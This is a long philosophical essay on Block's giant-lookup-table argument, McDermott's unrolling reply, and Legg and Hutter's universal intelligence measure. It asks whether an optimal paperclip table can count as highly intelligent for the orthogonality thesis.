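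Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that one person can have more of than another. For example, a man of very limited ability with a photographic memory might recite brilliant philosophical remarks that a team of philosophers wrote for him. He is not clever, and his conversation is not evidence that he is. But he wants to seem clever and has a plan for doing so, so he thinks, and in Block's sense he is intelligent. Block holds that the lookup table has no wants, plans or other mental states.

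The orthogonality thesis is about levels of intelligence, by which Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning. This skill comes in degrees, so Block's argument does not directly show that the table would score low on Bostrom's scale. It threatens premise 2 of the existence argument only if a system must think to be highly intelligent. That requirement seems natural if "skill at planning" means that the system plans, and much less natural if it means that the system gets the results that good planning would get.

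### Is the verdict only a new meaning for a word?

Block first considers the objection that his argument would rule out intelligence in any computer, because people design every computer and one could credit its cleverness to them. He replies that his argument doesn't assume a machine's intelligence always belongs to its designers. If engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems by general methods, the intelligence is the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents did a great deal to produce it. But in the lookup table's case, a programmer thought of each answer in advance.

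A more serious objection is that we normally judge whether something is intelligent by what it can do, so Block is just giving the word a new meaning. Block replies with a story about a man named Jones, which he says the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at the same time, black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so they are in effect playing each other. Jones looks like a genius until someone finds out how he does it. People then stop thinking him a genius, without changing what they mean by "intelligent". Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for impressive performances that mislead us because they merely echo someone else's intelligence.

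The story establishes that much, but Jones is more like the radio than the table. The grandmasters respond to the game as it is played, and if they left he could no longer play well. A behaviourist can therefore say that Jones never had the capacity to play brilliant chess and so is not a counterexample. Block's example of someone who knows only English but memorises a huge stock of responses in Chinese is closer to the table. This person can converse in Chinese with no further help, and so does have the capacity, but it still seems wrong to credit them with the wit or good sense of what they recite.

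Block says in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary sort, and that this would be equally true if the table had come into existence by accident. There would then be nobody whose intelligence it could echo, so echoing is not his ultimate objection to the machine.

Another objection is to ask what Block would say if he turned out to be such a machine. Block is not sure, but one answer he considers is that "intelligence" might refer to whatever kind of processing humans use, as "water" refers to whatever is in lakes and rivers, even if people once had the wrong idea of what that is. If so, discovering that humans use lookup tables would show that lookup tables are intelligent. Block says this does not damage his position, just as atheists can agree that if they were God, God would exist. He needs only the factual claim that humans don't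 work this way. He finds it absurd that someone long ago recorded your reply to his argument and put it in your brain, and he adds that research in cognitive psychology counts overwhelmingly against the idea that humans work this way.

This answer makes the case against the table depend on facts about people. In another footnote Block leans towards a different view, that a word may refer to whatever process humans use, but only if that process meets some minimum description. He would argue that conversation-searching machines do not meet it. On this view, if humans turned out to be lookup tables, we should conclude that humans are not intelligent. Block doesn't settle which answer is right, but the second fits better with his remark about elementary processing, which doesn't mention humans.

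### How long the conversation lasts

The team has to know how long the test will last before it can write the table, so one might object that a proper test should have no fixed length. Block replies that people have a limit too. Few could pass a 90-year test and nobody could pass a 500-year one, so if intelligence required the ability to pass a test of any length, humans would not be intelligent.

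The critic can set death and boredom aside and reply that people with unlimited memory and motivation could presumably talk sensibly for ever, while the table would still run out. Block accepts this difference. But to describe it, he says, one has to separate the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation and imagine changing only the last two. The critic is then talking about what goes on inside the system, as psychologism recommends. Block also points out that a team could keep adding strings to the table during the conversation without ever hearing the judge. If so, even the capacity to continue for ever would not be enough for intelligence.

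The fixed length does not separate Block's machine from the tables in the existence argument, which also cover a set number of steps.

### How big the table would be

To estimate the size of his list, Block starts from about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He assumes, quite arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible strings.

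This figure is too low for the machine he describes, which must reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, including the nonsense that the estimate leaves out. McDermott estimates the number of messages the judge could send. With 95 possible characters and a limit of 500 per message, there are about 7.3 × 10^988 messages, nearly all gibberish. He then restricts the judge to the 10,000 most common words, at most 85 words per message, a little punctuation and a few invented words, such as names. That leaves about 3.3 × 10^367 messages. A cubic Planck length is far smaller than any known particle, and the observable universe contains only about 2 × 10^185 of them, so even a table covering only the judge's first message would not fit.

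McDermott assumes about 50 exchanges in an hour and gives the total as roughly 10^17,500, but 367 times 50 is 18,350, so the tree needs more than 10^18,350 entries. The error doesn't affect his argument. Even a table for much shorter conversations would be too large to build. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts conversations of 100 words in total, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and gets 10^400. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the table is finite because the conversation has a maximum length, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with that length.

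Block mentions some ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. But there are still about 4 × 10^58 ways to string 20 of those words together. After two messages of that length from the judge, the table would need more than 10^117 rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block also suggests combining a small tree with tricks like ELIZA's. That might save a great deal of space, but the result would no longer be a pure lookup table, and one would need a new argument to show that it was unintelligent. McDermott insists on the full table for this reason. He argues that nobody has found a short list of tricks that makes the table much smaller while it still passes the test and looks trivial.

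Block's main reply is that the table's size doesn't matter. The behaviourist is defining intelligence, and a definition must hold in every possible case. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man, there are no married bachelors even in a universe with different physics. So one possible machine that replies sensibly without intelligence is enough to refute the behaviourist's definition. In 1981 Block also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the whole table could fit inside something the size of a head. In the textbook chapter he says the machine is "only logically possible, not physically possible".

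This reply works against a definition of thinking, but Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, argues that Turing never offered one. Turing called his test a criterion, and in a 1952 broadcast he said he did not want to give a definition of thinking. Copeland takes Turing to claim that whatever passes the test does in fact think. A table that could exist only in a very different universe is no evidence against that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reaches a similar position, with the caveat that even if physics rules out the giant table, it may allow other ways to imitate intelligence.

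People who defend the orthogonality thesis with a lookup table cannot use Copeland's reply, because their own table is also too big to exist. Their argument needs only logical possibility. If being only logically possible disqualified Block's machine as a counterexample to premise 2, it would also disqualify the perfect paperclip table as an example of a highly intelligent agent. They must instead argue that the table is intelligent, define intelligence so that it counts, or use a different machine.

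One could also deny that the machine is logically possible. Block argues that it is because its description contains no contradiction, and philosophers disagree about whether coherently conceiving of something shows that it is possible. But a defender of the existence argument can't easily make this objection either, since the tables in that argument are possible on the same grounds.

Some critics amend the definition of intelligence to require that a system reply sensibly without an explosion in the resources it uses, an idea from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Block answers that critics who make this change already concede that internal processing matters.

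### From conversation to a whole robot

The machine described so far can only type. To refute behaviourism about intelligence in general, Block has to show that a lookup table could also control a body. Typed conversation consists of separate characters, but light, sound and pressure seem to vary continuously. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no finite table can cover them.

Block gives two reasons to think that the number of possible inputs is finite. In the first, he supposes that a thin layer over all your sense organs rounds off every stimulus, so that a strength of 0.111... becomes 0.11. If the rounding is fine enough, he argues, it will make no difference to your brain or your behaviour. There are finitely many rounded values, and finitely many sequences of them can occur in a limited time.

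Block relies more on a second reason, which does not depend on human biology. Suppose Martians have eyes like film cameras, which send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures of a given size, and so finitely many series of a given length. Nobody would say that the Martians lacked intelligence because of their eyes. An intelligent being can therefore have a finite number of possible inputs, and programmers could in principle list every series and write a response for each. Block argues that the resulting robot would have all the behavioural capacities of an intelligent being but only the intelligence of a toaster.

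The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Blockhead in this form, as a creature that looks human and has a stored response for every input it could distinguish at each stage of its life. McDermott thinks this version is much harder to specify than the typing one. Its responses would be small bursts of energy to the muscles, and dividing continuous movement into such steps is a major problem in control engineering. The team would also need a model of the robot's surroundings to know which inputs are physically possible. The robot might need to comment on a passing jet, for example, and the team would have to predict the other player's moves in a game of table tennis. If the team instead covered every mathematically possible input, almost all of the table would describe worlds of random noise.

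These are real problems for a team that has to decide what Aunt Bertha would do in each case. They are less serious for a table filled in by backward induction for a given goal, because the designer has already specified the environment. A row for something that has no chance of happening can contain any response, since it doesn't affect expected utility.

A table that only converses cannot make paperclips or count sand, but the robot's table is a policy of the kind the existence argument needs. It could be the policy of a person who goes to the shop when the milk runs out, or the optimal policy for making paperclips. Backward induction would have computed the paperclip policy without any programmer having to think of its moves, so Block could not say that it merely repeats someone's clever ideas. His more basic objection still applies, because looking up a row is just as simple when the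 row contains the best possible move.

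## Arguments that the table might be intelligent after all

McDermott agrees that looking up a row takes no intelligence, but he thinks Block's readers are looking at the wrong part of the machine. They picture a clerk who finds the row and copies out the answer, and they conclude that the machine has no intelligence because the clerk needs none. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for example, compare the table to someone who can give square roots only by looking them up, and therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that they are treating one part of a computer as a person and asking what that person understands. Every computer has a part like that. Java programs run on software that looks up what to do for each instruction code, but we can't tell from this what the whole program can do. He thinks Aunt Bertha should be compared with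 the whole system, including the table.

McDermott then argues that the whole system might be a mind in an unusual form.

### Unrolling Aunt Bertha

McDermott's argument starts from a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. He sets aside whether the program has conscious experiences and requires only that its beliefs and intentions match hers. He claims only that cognitive science leaves open the possibility of writing such a program. People who think no program could have a mind will reject this starting point, but they don't need Block's table, because on their view every program that passes Turing's test is mindless.

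The model is a loop that handles the judge's messages one at a time, reacting to each using a store of beliefs and then updating the store. McDermott turns it into a table in five steps.

1. Add a counter for the time left, so that the loop must end within the hour.
2. Replace the instruction to read a message with a separate branch for each message the judge could type. By McDermott's count, that makes about 10^367 branches.
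3. Each branch now has a known message and a known store of beliefs, so do all its calculations in advance. Work out the reply, the timing of each character and the updated beliefs. If the model makes a random choice, draw the random number now and keep it.
4. Put a fresh copy of the loop at the end of each branch, with the new beliefs and less time on the counter. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every branch runs out of time.
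5. Rearrange the branches into one long list of the form "if the judge's first message was X and the second was Y, print Z". Nothing consults the store of beliefs any more, so delete it.

Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, may "unroll" a loop by writing out its repeated action, for example, three times per pass, so that the machine checks less often whether it has finished. McDermott unrolls the whole conversation and proves that the result is equivalent to Block's table.

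He then asks at which step the program stops being intelligent. Every version gives the same replies, so if Aunt Bertha has a doctorate in mathematics, every version can discuss mathematics as she would. McDermott finds no plausible point at which the mental states disappear, and concludes that the table has whatever mental states the model had. The table lacks only a future, because it stops after an hour. The roboticist Hans Moravec seems to go further. According to hal (1999), in *Re*, an email to a discussion list, he considers the table no less conscious than an ordinary program that passes the test.

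### One storage slot, 147 trillion branches

Suppose the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and warns that there will be a question about it later. An ordinary program puts "Pradeep" in a storage slot called a register, and prints whatever is in the slot when the judge asks for the name. The same rule works for any name.

A pure lookup table has no slot for a name, so it needs a separate branch for each one. If a name can be any string of up to ten letters, there are about 147 trillion names. Each branch needs its own copy of the rest of the conversation, with a row for every later message, and the copies are nearly identical except where the reply contains the name.

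McDermott uses this example to explain why he forbids shortcuts. If a programmer adds a register to shrink the table, then another for the judge's age and another for the topic, the table gradually becomes an ordinary program. The example also shows that unrolling a program removes the single stored item that affects every later reply depending on the name. In the ordinary program, changing that item changes all those replies. In the table, the name affects only which row comes next, so someone would have to edit a vast number of rows one by one to make the machine call Pradeep "Michio" from now on.

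### Whether the thinking survives

McDermott's question about which step ends the intelligence is less powerful than it looks, because thinking could fade gradually during the unrolling. Removing grains one at a time eventually destroys a heap of sand, though no single grain marks its end. To judge whether thinking fades in the same way, we need to look at what the steps do.

If the wire is good in the first round, the paperclip machine that searches exhaustively calculates that running is worth 9 paperclips and upgrading is worth 10, so it upgrades. Step 3 does this calculation in advance and keeps only the instruction "upgrade". When the table is used, nothing compares 9 with 10, because whoever or whatever built the table already did.

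Something with Aunt Bertha's mind also thinks of every reply in the table. To find out how the model would answer a message, step 3 has to run the part of the model that reacts to messages. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless". The rules for rewriting the code are mindless, but he assumes that the model has a mind, and the construction runs it for every possible state of the conversation, more than 10^18,350 times.

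This is a problem for another of McDermott's rules, which excludes tables written by people. He imagines one actor typing Aunt Bertha's replies. The judge is then clearly talking to the actor. He then imagines hiring an actor for each possible first message, and each records a reply before the judge has typed anything. With more actors, the recordings stay two messages ahead, then three, until the actors have recorded the whole tree. The delay between recording and playback grows, but McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors. He concludes that such a table only transmits other people's thoughts and cannot count as a contestant in its own right.

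If we replace the actors with copies of the model, the same reasoning implies that the unrolled table is a transmitter too. McDermott might say that the actors are only pretending to be Aunt Bertha, whereas the model has her mind, so the table carries on that mind instead of transmitting someone else's. This reply seems too weak, because if Aunt Bertha recorded her own answers in advance, the recording would not be thinking when someone played it.

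Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (GLUT stands for "Giant Lookup Table"), takes a similar view of a table computed from a specification of a human brain, though the post is about consciousness, not intelligence. He asks whether a body controlled by such a table would be a zombie, which in philosophy means something that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience. He argues that the table can produce a speech about consciousness because a conscious calculation filled it in, just as a mobile phone can because there is a conscious person at the other end. He adds that this calculation would create countless people, some in extreme pain and most of them mad, since most possible sequences of inputs make no sense.

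One of McDermott's replies to the charge that no thinking is left when the table runs is that each stage of the table's conversation corresponds to a state of the model. If the judge has set three arithmetic problems, the model remembers them in the matching state. The model has no state in which it remembers looking up its replies, just as people don't remember signals passing between parts of their brains. So the table might have Aunt Bertha's memories, but not those of a clerk who looks up replies.

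McDermott also replies to the objection that unrolling leaves only dispositions to behave, so that the table has beliefs only if behaviourism is true. One difficulty for behaviourists is that a belief seems to have endless effects on behaviour. McDermott answers that the effects are limited in an hour-long test, so each of Aunt Bertha's beliefs could be defined by a huge but finite list of what she would type in each situation.

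This may solve the problem of defining beliefs, but it doesn't show that anything in the table functions as a belief. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson object that the table's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. McDermott says the difference is only a matter of detail. The example of the name suggests that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson are right, because one belief guides many replies in the model, but no single thing does so in the table.

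Nick Tarleton raises a further problem in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He imagines a tiny table that covers only a few sentences. As long as the conversation keeps to those sentences, the tiny table behaves exactly like the giant one. So if the giant table is conscious, either the tiny one is too or the consciousness depends on rows that nobody ever uses. The same problem applies to thinking. An hour's conversation with Block's machine uses about 50 rows. If we deleted all the others, that conversation would run exactly as before, but what remained would be a script. By contrast, if we deleted all the code that the Aunt Bertha model didn't use in an hour's conversation, the remaining code would still store the judge's name, compare it with other things and use it later.

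A behaviourist can reply that the unused rows matter because they give the machine the capacity to answer other questions. That is a good reason to say that the giant table can do more than the script, but not that it was thinking during the conversation while the script was not. The unrolling therefore seems to preserve the capacity and move the thinking to when the table was built.

Block could also deny that the model was thinking. He imagines a robot whose computer holds a description of someone's psychology and works out what that person would do. He then replaces the computer with a tiny person who knows only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, about how the described person's mind works. Asked for a favourite philosopher, the robot says "Heraclitus" because the tiny person has deduced that the person described would make that noise, but nobody in the robot understood the question.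 If McDermott's model works like this, it does no thinking that unrolling could preserve or move.

Block admits that this is only a sketch of an argument. He doesn't conclude that every program lacks thought, and he says in a footnote that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. The robot falls short because its internal states do not cause one another the way our mental states do. McDermott can choose a model that meets this condition, but the unrolled table would still fail it.

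### Ben-Yami on the machine's words

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. He concludes that Block's example supports some version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that as far as psychology is concerned "there may be chaos inside".

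Block designed the machine to give faultless replies, so Ben-Yami's position depends on finding a fault in them. The obvious candidates are weak. The machine knows nothing of recent news, but Block points out that neither would an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who had been away for 25 years. If the machine's responses are fixed, it repeats a conversation whenever a judge types the same things, but McDermott notes that any physical system would do this if someone could reset it to its starting state.

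A better candidate is that the machine's words are not really its own. An actor who says "I have murdered my father" on stage is not confessing, though the sounds are the same as in a confession. We can tell this without looking inside the actor's head, because we know about the script and the theatre. One could argue that Block's machine likewise recites sentences but never asserts anything, and that reciting and asserting are different kinds of linguistic behaviour.

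This would explain the verdict without psychologism, but it stretches the word "behaviour" to include where the words came from. Block's target was the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies, and the machine has that capacity whether it recites or asserts. So Ben-Yami's conclusion could be true of a richer behaviourism while Block's argument still refutes the simpler one. The dispute is also conceptual, rather than about evidence from brain science. Ben-Yami told Marshall, in *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, that brain research cannot contribute to traditional philosophical questions because they are conceptual, and Block's argument needs only a possible machine.

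Ben-Yami's view is more helpful to the existence argument than Block's. The optimal paperclip table need not use language, so a fault in linguistic behaviour would not affect it. If internal chaos does not rule out intelligence and the table's actions are perfect, the remaining objection to calling it intelligent is weak. A defender would still have to show that actions cannot be borrowed in the way words can.

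### Tables with no author

An action can be credited to someone else's intelligence only if someone else thought of it. Block could credit his machine's puns to the programmers, but nobody thought of the moves an endgame tablebase leads to. De Man's program worked them out from the rules of chess. McDermott makes the same point about game-playing programs in general, which can find a forced win far deeper than their programmers could ever see.

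The designer of a table made by backward induction supplies the goal, the available actions and the probabilities, and the rest is arithmetic. If that arithmetic counted as solving problems by general methods, Block would have to credit it to the machine and not to the designer. Backward induction is general, but it learns nothing from one case that it can use in the next, and it does the same calculation for every history, however silly. If that counts as thinking, it happened when the table was built, as in the Aunt Bertha case; if it doesn't, the table acts perfectly although nothing has ever thought about its moves.

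Yudkowsky treats a table that talks like a person as vastly improbable and asks what picked it out from all the other possible tables. In the three-round paperclip game, the answer is backward induction, which finds the one optimal table among 16,384 possible tables. Nothing in that calculation needs to be conscious. Yudkowsky's question therefore gives us a reason to look for a conscious source when a table is full of philosophy papers about inner experience, but not when it only lists when to upgrade a machine.

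Yudkowsky also considers a table drawn by pure chance from a vast bin. If it happened to write philosophy papers, he thinks it would not be conscious, because "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs". McDermott says that chance tables would include one that settles every mathematical conjecture people care about and one that composes symphonies in the style of Mozart, though nearly all the others would print gibberish. He thinks most of these capable tables would have no mental states. But if a chance table could pass Turing's test, he says, we could not dismiss the possibility that it was an optimised version of a mind.

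In the paperclip game, the optimal table could actually arise by accident. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 14 rows, writing "run" for heads and "upgrade" for tails, would have a 1 in 16,384 chance of producing it. The result would be identical to a table computed by backward induction. If a table's intelligence depended on its origin, one of these tables could be intelligent and the other not, even though they work in exactly the same way.

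Block avoids this result because he thinks an accidental table would be just as unintelligent as one that people wrote. In his footnote on accidents, he calls the machine's responses "mere echoes" and stresses "mere", which refers to how elementary the processing is. The programmers in his main argument therefore explain why the machine fools us, not why it is unintelligent. His objection still applies to an optimal table, even if it has no author.

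If everything depends on the processing, as the footnote suggests, Block's vagueness about "richness" matters more. He considers whether all unintelligent machines that pass the test might share "very simple processes operating over enormous memories". He doubts it, because the robot that simulates someone's psychology might not need an enormous memory or use especially simple processing.

McDermott's view that a table is as intelligent as the program someone unrolled to make it gives the existence argument only limited support. If the program was a rich, humanlike mind whose final goal was to make paperclips, the table may be highly intelligent. But then the existence argument assumes what it was meant to prove, that a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible. If the program was exhaustive search, the existence argument doesn't assume its conclusion, but the table is only as intelligent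 as exhaustive search.

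## Intelligence defined by performance alone

McDermott credits a table with the intelligence of the program it came from. If performance alone defines intelligence, a table's origin doesn't affect how intelligent it is. Legg and Hutter (2007) propose such a definition in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Armstrong's definition is nearly the same, but Legg and Hutter turn theirs into a formula, so we can work out how well a lookup table would score.

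Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Nearly all describe an individual who succeeds at something in an environment. Many also stress learning or new situations, which implies that the individual doesn't know the environment in advance. Other definitions list abilities such as reasoning and planning. Legg and Hutter treat these abilities as causes of success and define intelligence by the success itself, since some machines might succeed through abilities that humans don't have.

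### The formula

An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a program could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.

V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. A reward is a number that the agent receives with each observation. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they need to set goals for agents that may not understand language, much as a trainer uses treats with a dog. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing one is best. If they are biased, a good agent will learn this from the results and change its guess.

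K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

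Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. If a test shows the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but few people would call that the intelligent answer.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Before each move, it considers every environment that could have produced its observations so far, giving more weight to those that are simple and made these observations likely. It then searches exhaustively through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment, and the search would be infeasible anyway.

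The formula does not penalize this calculation. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent can calculate for a billion years between moves without lowering its score. Trial and error inside the environment can lower the score, though, because little reward may be left by the time the agent finds out what works.

### The reply to Block and Searle

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter concede that Block's objection applies to any test that considers only external behaviour, which includes most intelligence tests. They reply that an agent with a very high score can, by definition, succeed at many different tasks in many different settings. "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", they write, or whether it uses an absurdly large table of precomputed answers.

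Legg and Hutter give a similar reply to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules to answer questions in Chinese as if they understood it. Legg and Hutter say that if understanding improves performance in some environment, the score already reflects it, and that if it never makes a measurable difference, it doesn't matter for their purpose of building powerful and flexible machines.

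Block asks whether the lookup table thinks. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't need to know, which is reasonable for engineers but gives Block no reason to change his mind.

Legg and Hutter also reject definitions, such as those of Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, that require an intelligent system to work with limited resources. They call this requirement "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are a fundamental part of reality, every real machine is subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If they are not, we might someday build extremely powerful machines, and it would be odd to deny that these were intelligent just because they used a lot of computation. They add that if a rat had human-level abilities, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

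Legg and Hutter's claim that a limit on resources would be superfluous holds only for machines that could exist. The giant tables in Block's argument and the existence argument could not exist, so a limit would make a difference to them. For these tables, Legg and Hutter have to rely on their other claim, that a limit would be wrong.

### A finite table that scores almost as well as AIXI

Suppose we write a table of AIXI's responses to every possible sequence of observations and rewards over its first T moves. A machine follows this table and then repeats one fixed action forever. The table is finite because Legg and Hutter allow only finitely many possible inputs at each step. By making T large enough, we can bring the machine's score as close to AIXI's as we like.

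The proof relies on two facts: the total reward in any environment is at most 1, and the weights of all the environments also add up to at most 1. The second is true because a program's weight equals the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program. In the version of complexity that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of a longer one, so one series of tosses can produce at most one program, and the chances cannot add up to more than 1.

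Suppose we want the table to score within 0.01 of AIXI.

1. Infinitely many environments share a total weight of at most 1, so we can pick a finite number of them that carry all but 0.005 of it. Even if the table earns nothing in the others and AIXI earns the full reward, the table loses at most 0.005 there.
2. In each environment we picked, the table earns as much as AIXI until the table runs out. After that it can fall behind by at most what AIXI still expects to earn. AIXI's total is at most 1, so this remainder shrinks towards zero as T grows.
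3. We picked finitely many environments, so we can choose one T that makes the remainder smaller than 0.005 in all of them. Their weights add up to at most 1, so the table loses less than 0.005 there as well.

The total loss is less than 0.01, and the same steps work for any smaller margin. The proof uses nothing special about AIXI, so for any agent there is a finite table that scores almost as well or better.

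*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a similar result for a version of the score in which later rewards count for less. Its limit on the loss is the same in every environment. If each reward counts for 95% as much as one a step earlier, a table of AIXI's first 90 moves scores within 0.01 of AIXI. With only two possible inputs per move, that table would have about 1.2 × 10^27 rows.

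No program could fill in such tables for every T, because it would amount to a way of computing AIXI. But each table exists mathematically and is logically possible, so on Legg and Hutter's definition a lookup table can be almost as intelligent as anything could be.

### Does this refute the definition?

Block would say that how a machine succeeds matters to whether it is intelligent. One of the ten definitions, from the American Psychological Association, gives him some support because it includes the ability to overcome obstacles "by taking thought". Legg and Hutter count thinking as a means to success, and in people it usually is one. But psychologists wrote these definitions for creatures that have no giant lookup tables, so the definitions don't settle whether a machine that succeeds without thinking is intelligent.

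The intuition that tables are unintelligent isn't decisive either. Familiar tables, such as phone books and printed lists of square roots, each do only one thing. We are probably reluctant to call them intelligent partly because they are so narrow, which would also give them a low score on the formula. The AIXI table isn't narrow. If it faced a new game, it would in effect explore, notice patterns and improve, because its rows contain the responses of an agent that does so.

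The remaining part of the intuition is that nothing works out an answer while the table is running. This is a claim about the process, which no measure of performance can confirm or refute. The formula is a sensible measure of what a machine can achieve, and the table's high score is correct in that sense. The score is misleading only if we take it as evidence that the machine reasons.

Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from success in a single case. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each one and hands it over if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, saying yes is clearly the intelligent choice. But this time the questioner will shoot you if you say yes, so someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might survive by luck. Scoring an agent across all environments removes the effect of such accidents, but a machine could still owe its high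 score to luck in how it was made. A table filled in by tossing coins would score as highly as AIXI's if the entries happened to match.

### Why a table for one task scores badly

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as their example of a specialist. They say that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Deep Blue earns a high reward in one environment and little in the others. Chess also has a small weight in the score, because describing it takes many bits. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most about 10^−301 to the score.

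A very simple learning program described by Legg and Hutter would do better. It records the reward that followed each action for each observation, then takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. This program also uses a table, but fills it in from its own experience, so it can make some progress almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter show that such programs generally score higher if they also remember earlier steps, and higher again if they look further ahead. Because this ranking matches ordinary judgements, they take it as evidence that the formula measures intelligence.

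The 14-row paperclip table would score very badly. It covers three rounds, assumes that half the wire is good, and has no useful response to anything else. Its policy is optimal for its own game, but that is not enough for high intelligence on this definition. The same is true of a complete chess table, however many rows it has.

A broader paperclip machine could plan very well and still score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Their agents all pursue reward, and each environment determines what earns it. A machine whose only goal was making paperclips would ignore a reward for guessing coin tosses unless the reward helped it make paperclips. To test it fairly, we could keep the same range of environments but give credit for paperclips instead, with the total capped at 1. The proof about finite tables would still work, because it depends only on the cap and the weights. But one table would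 have to cover many kinds of world, so a separate table for each factory would not be enough.

### The choice of weights

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine, much as a short instruction in one programming language can be a long one in another. Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

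Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score if that choice is unrestricted. Suppose AIXI's first move is "left", and the reference machine gives 99% of the weight to an environment where starting with "left" leads to no reward ever and any other first move leads to the full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

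They also consider an AIXI that uses bad weights in its own reasoning. For any computable policy, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but stops all reward forever the first time the agent departs from it. If this environment has enough weight, AIXI will keep to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it, because departing could end all reward. For example, if the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI does the same and performs worse than random guessing.

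Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost the maximum under some choice of weights. So a table with one entry, repeated forever, can also be almost maximally intelligent. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory". The near-perfect score of AIXI's table is also relative, because it depends on using the same weights as AIXI.

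These weights are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should consider such reference machines unnatural. But nobody has found a principled way to choose the natural ones. We could require that programs translate easily between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then we have to choose the standard. In their survey, Legg and Hutter suggest measuring complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia, which would favour environments like ours. That seems sensible if we care about success in our world, but people must then decide which environments matter, and therefore what "a wide range" means in the definition.

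### What a competent policy reveals about the world

A table that does well at many goals must contain a lot of information about its environment. In the paperclip game, for example, if good wire turns up with probability q, the machine should upgrade on good wire in the first of three rounds only if q is above about 0.38. In a four-round version the threshold is about 0.16. So if the table for the three-round game has "run" in that row and the table for the four-round game has "upgrade", anyone who knows the rules can work out that q is between about 0.16 and 0.38, although neither table has an entry for q.

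*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. The term "world model" has several meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it for estimates, with a limit on their error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

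The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, that every state is reachable from every other and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent takes a goal as input and acts deterministically. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

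We can find the probability p that an action has a certain result by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to take the action 100 times. It meets the first goal if the result occurs at most r times, and the second if it occurs more than r times. The agent's moves show which goal it has chosen. If p is 0.3, an optimal agent chooses the second goal when r is below 30 and the first when r is 30 or more, so the value of r at which it switches reveals p.

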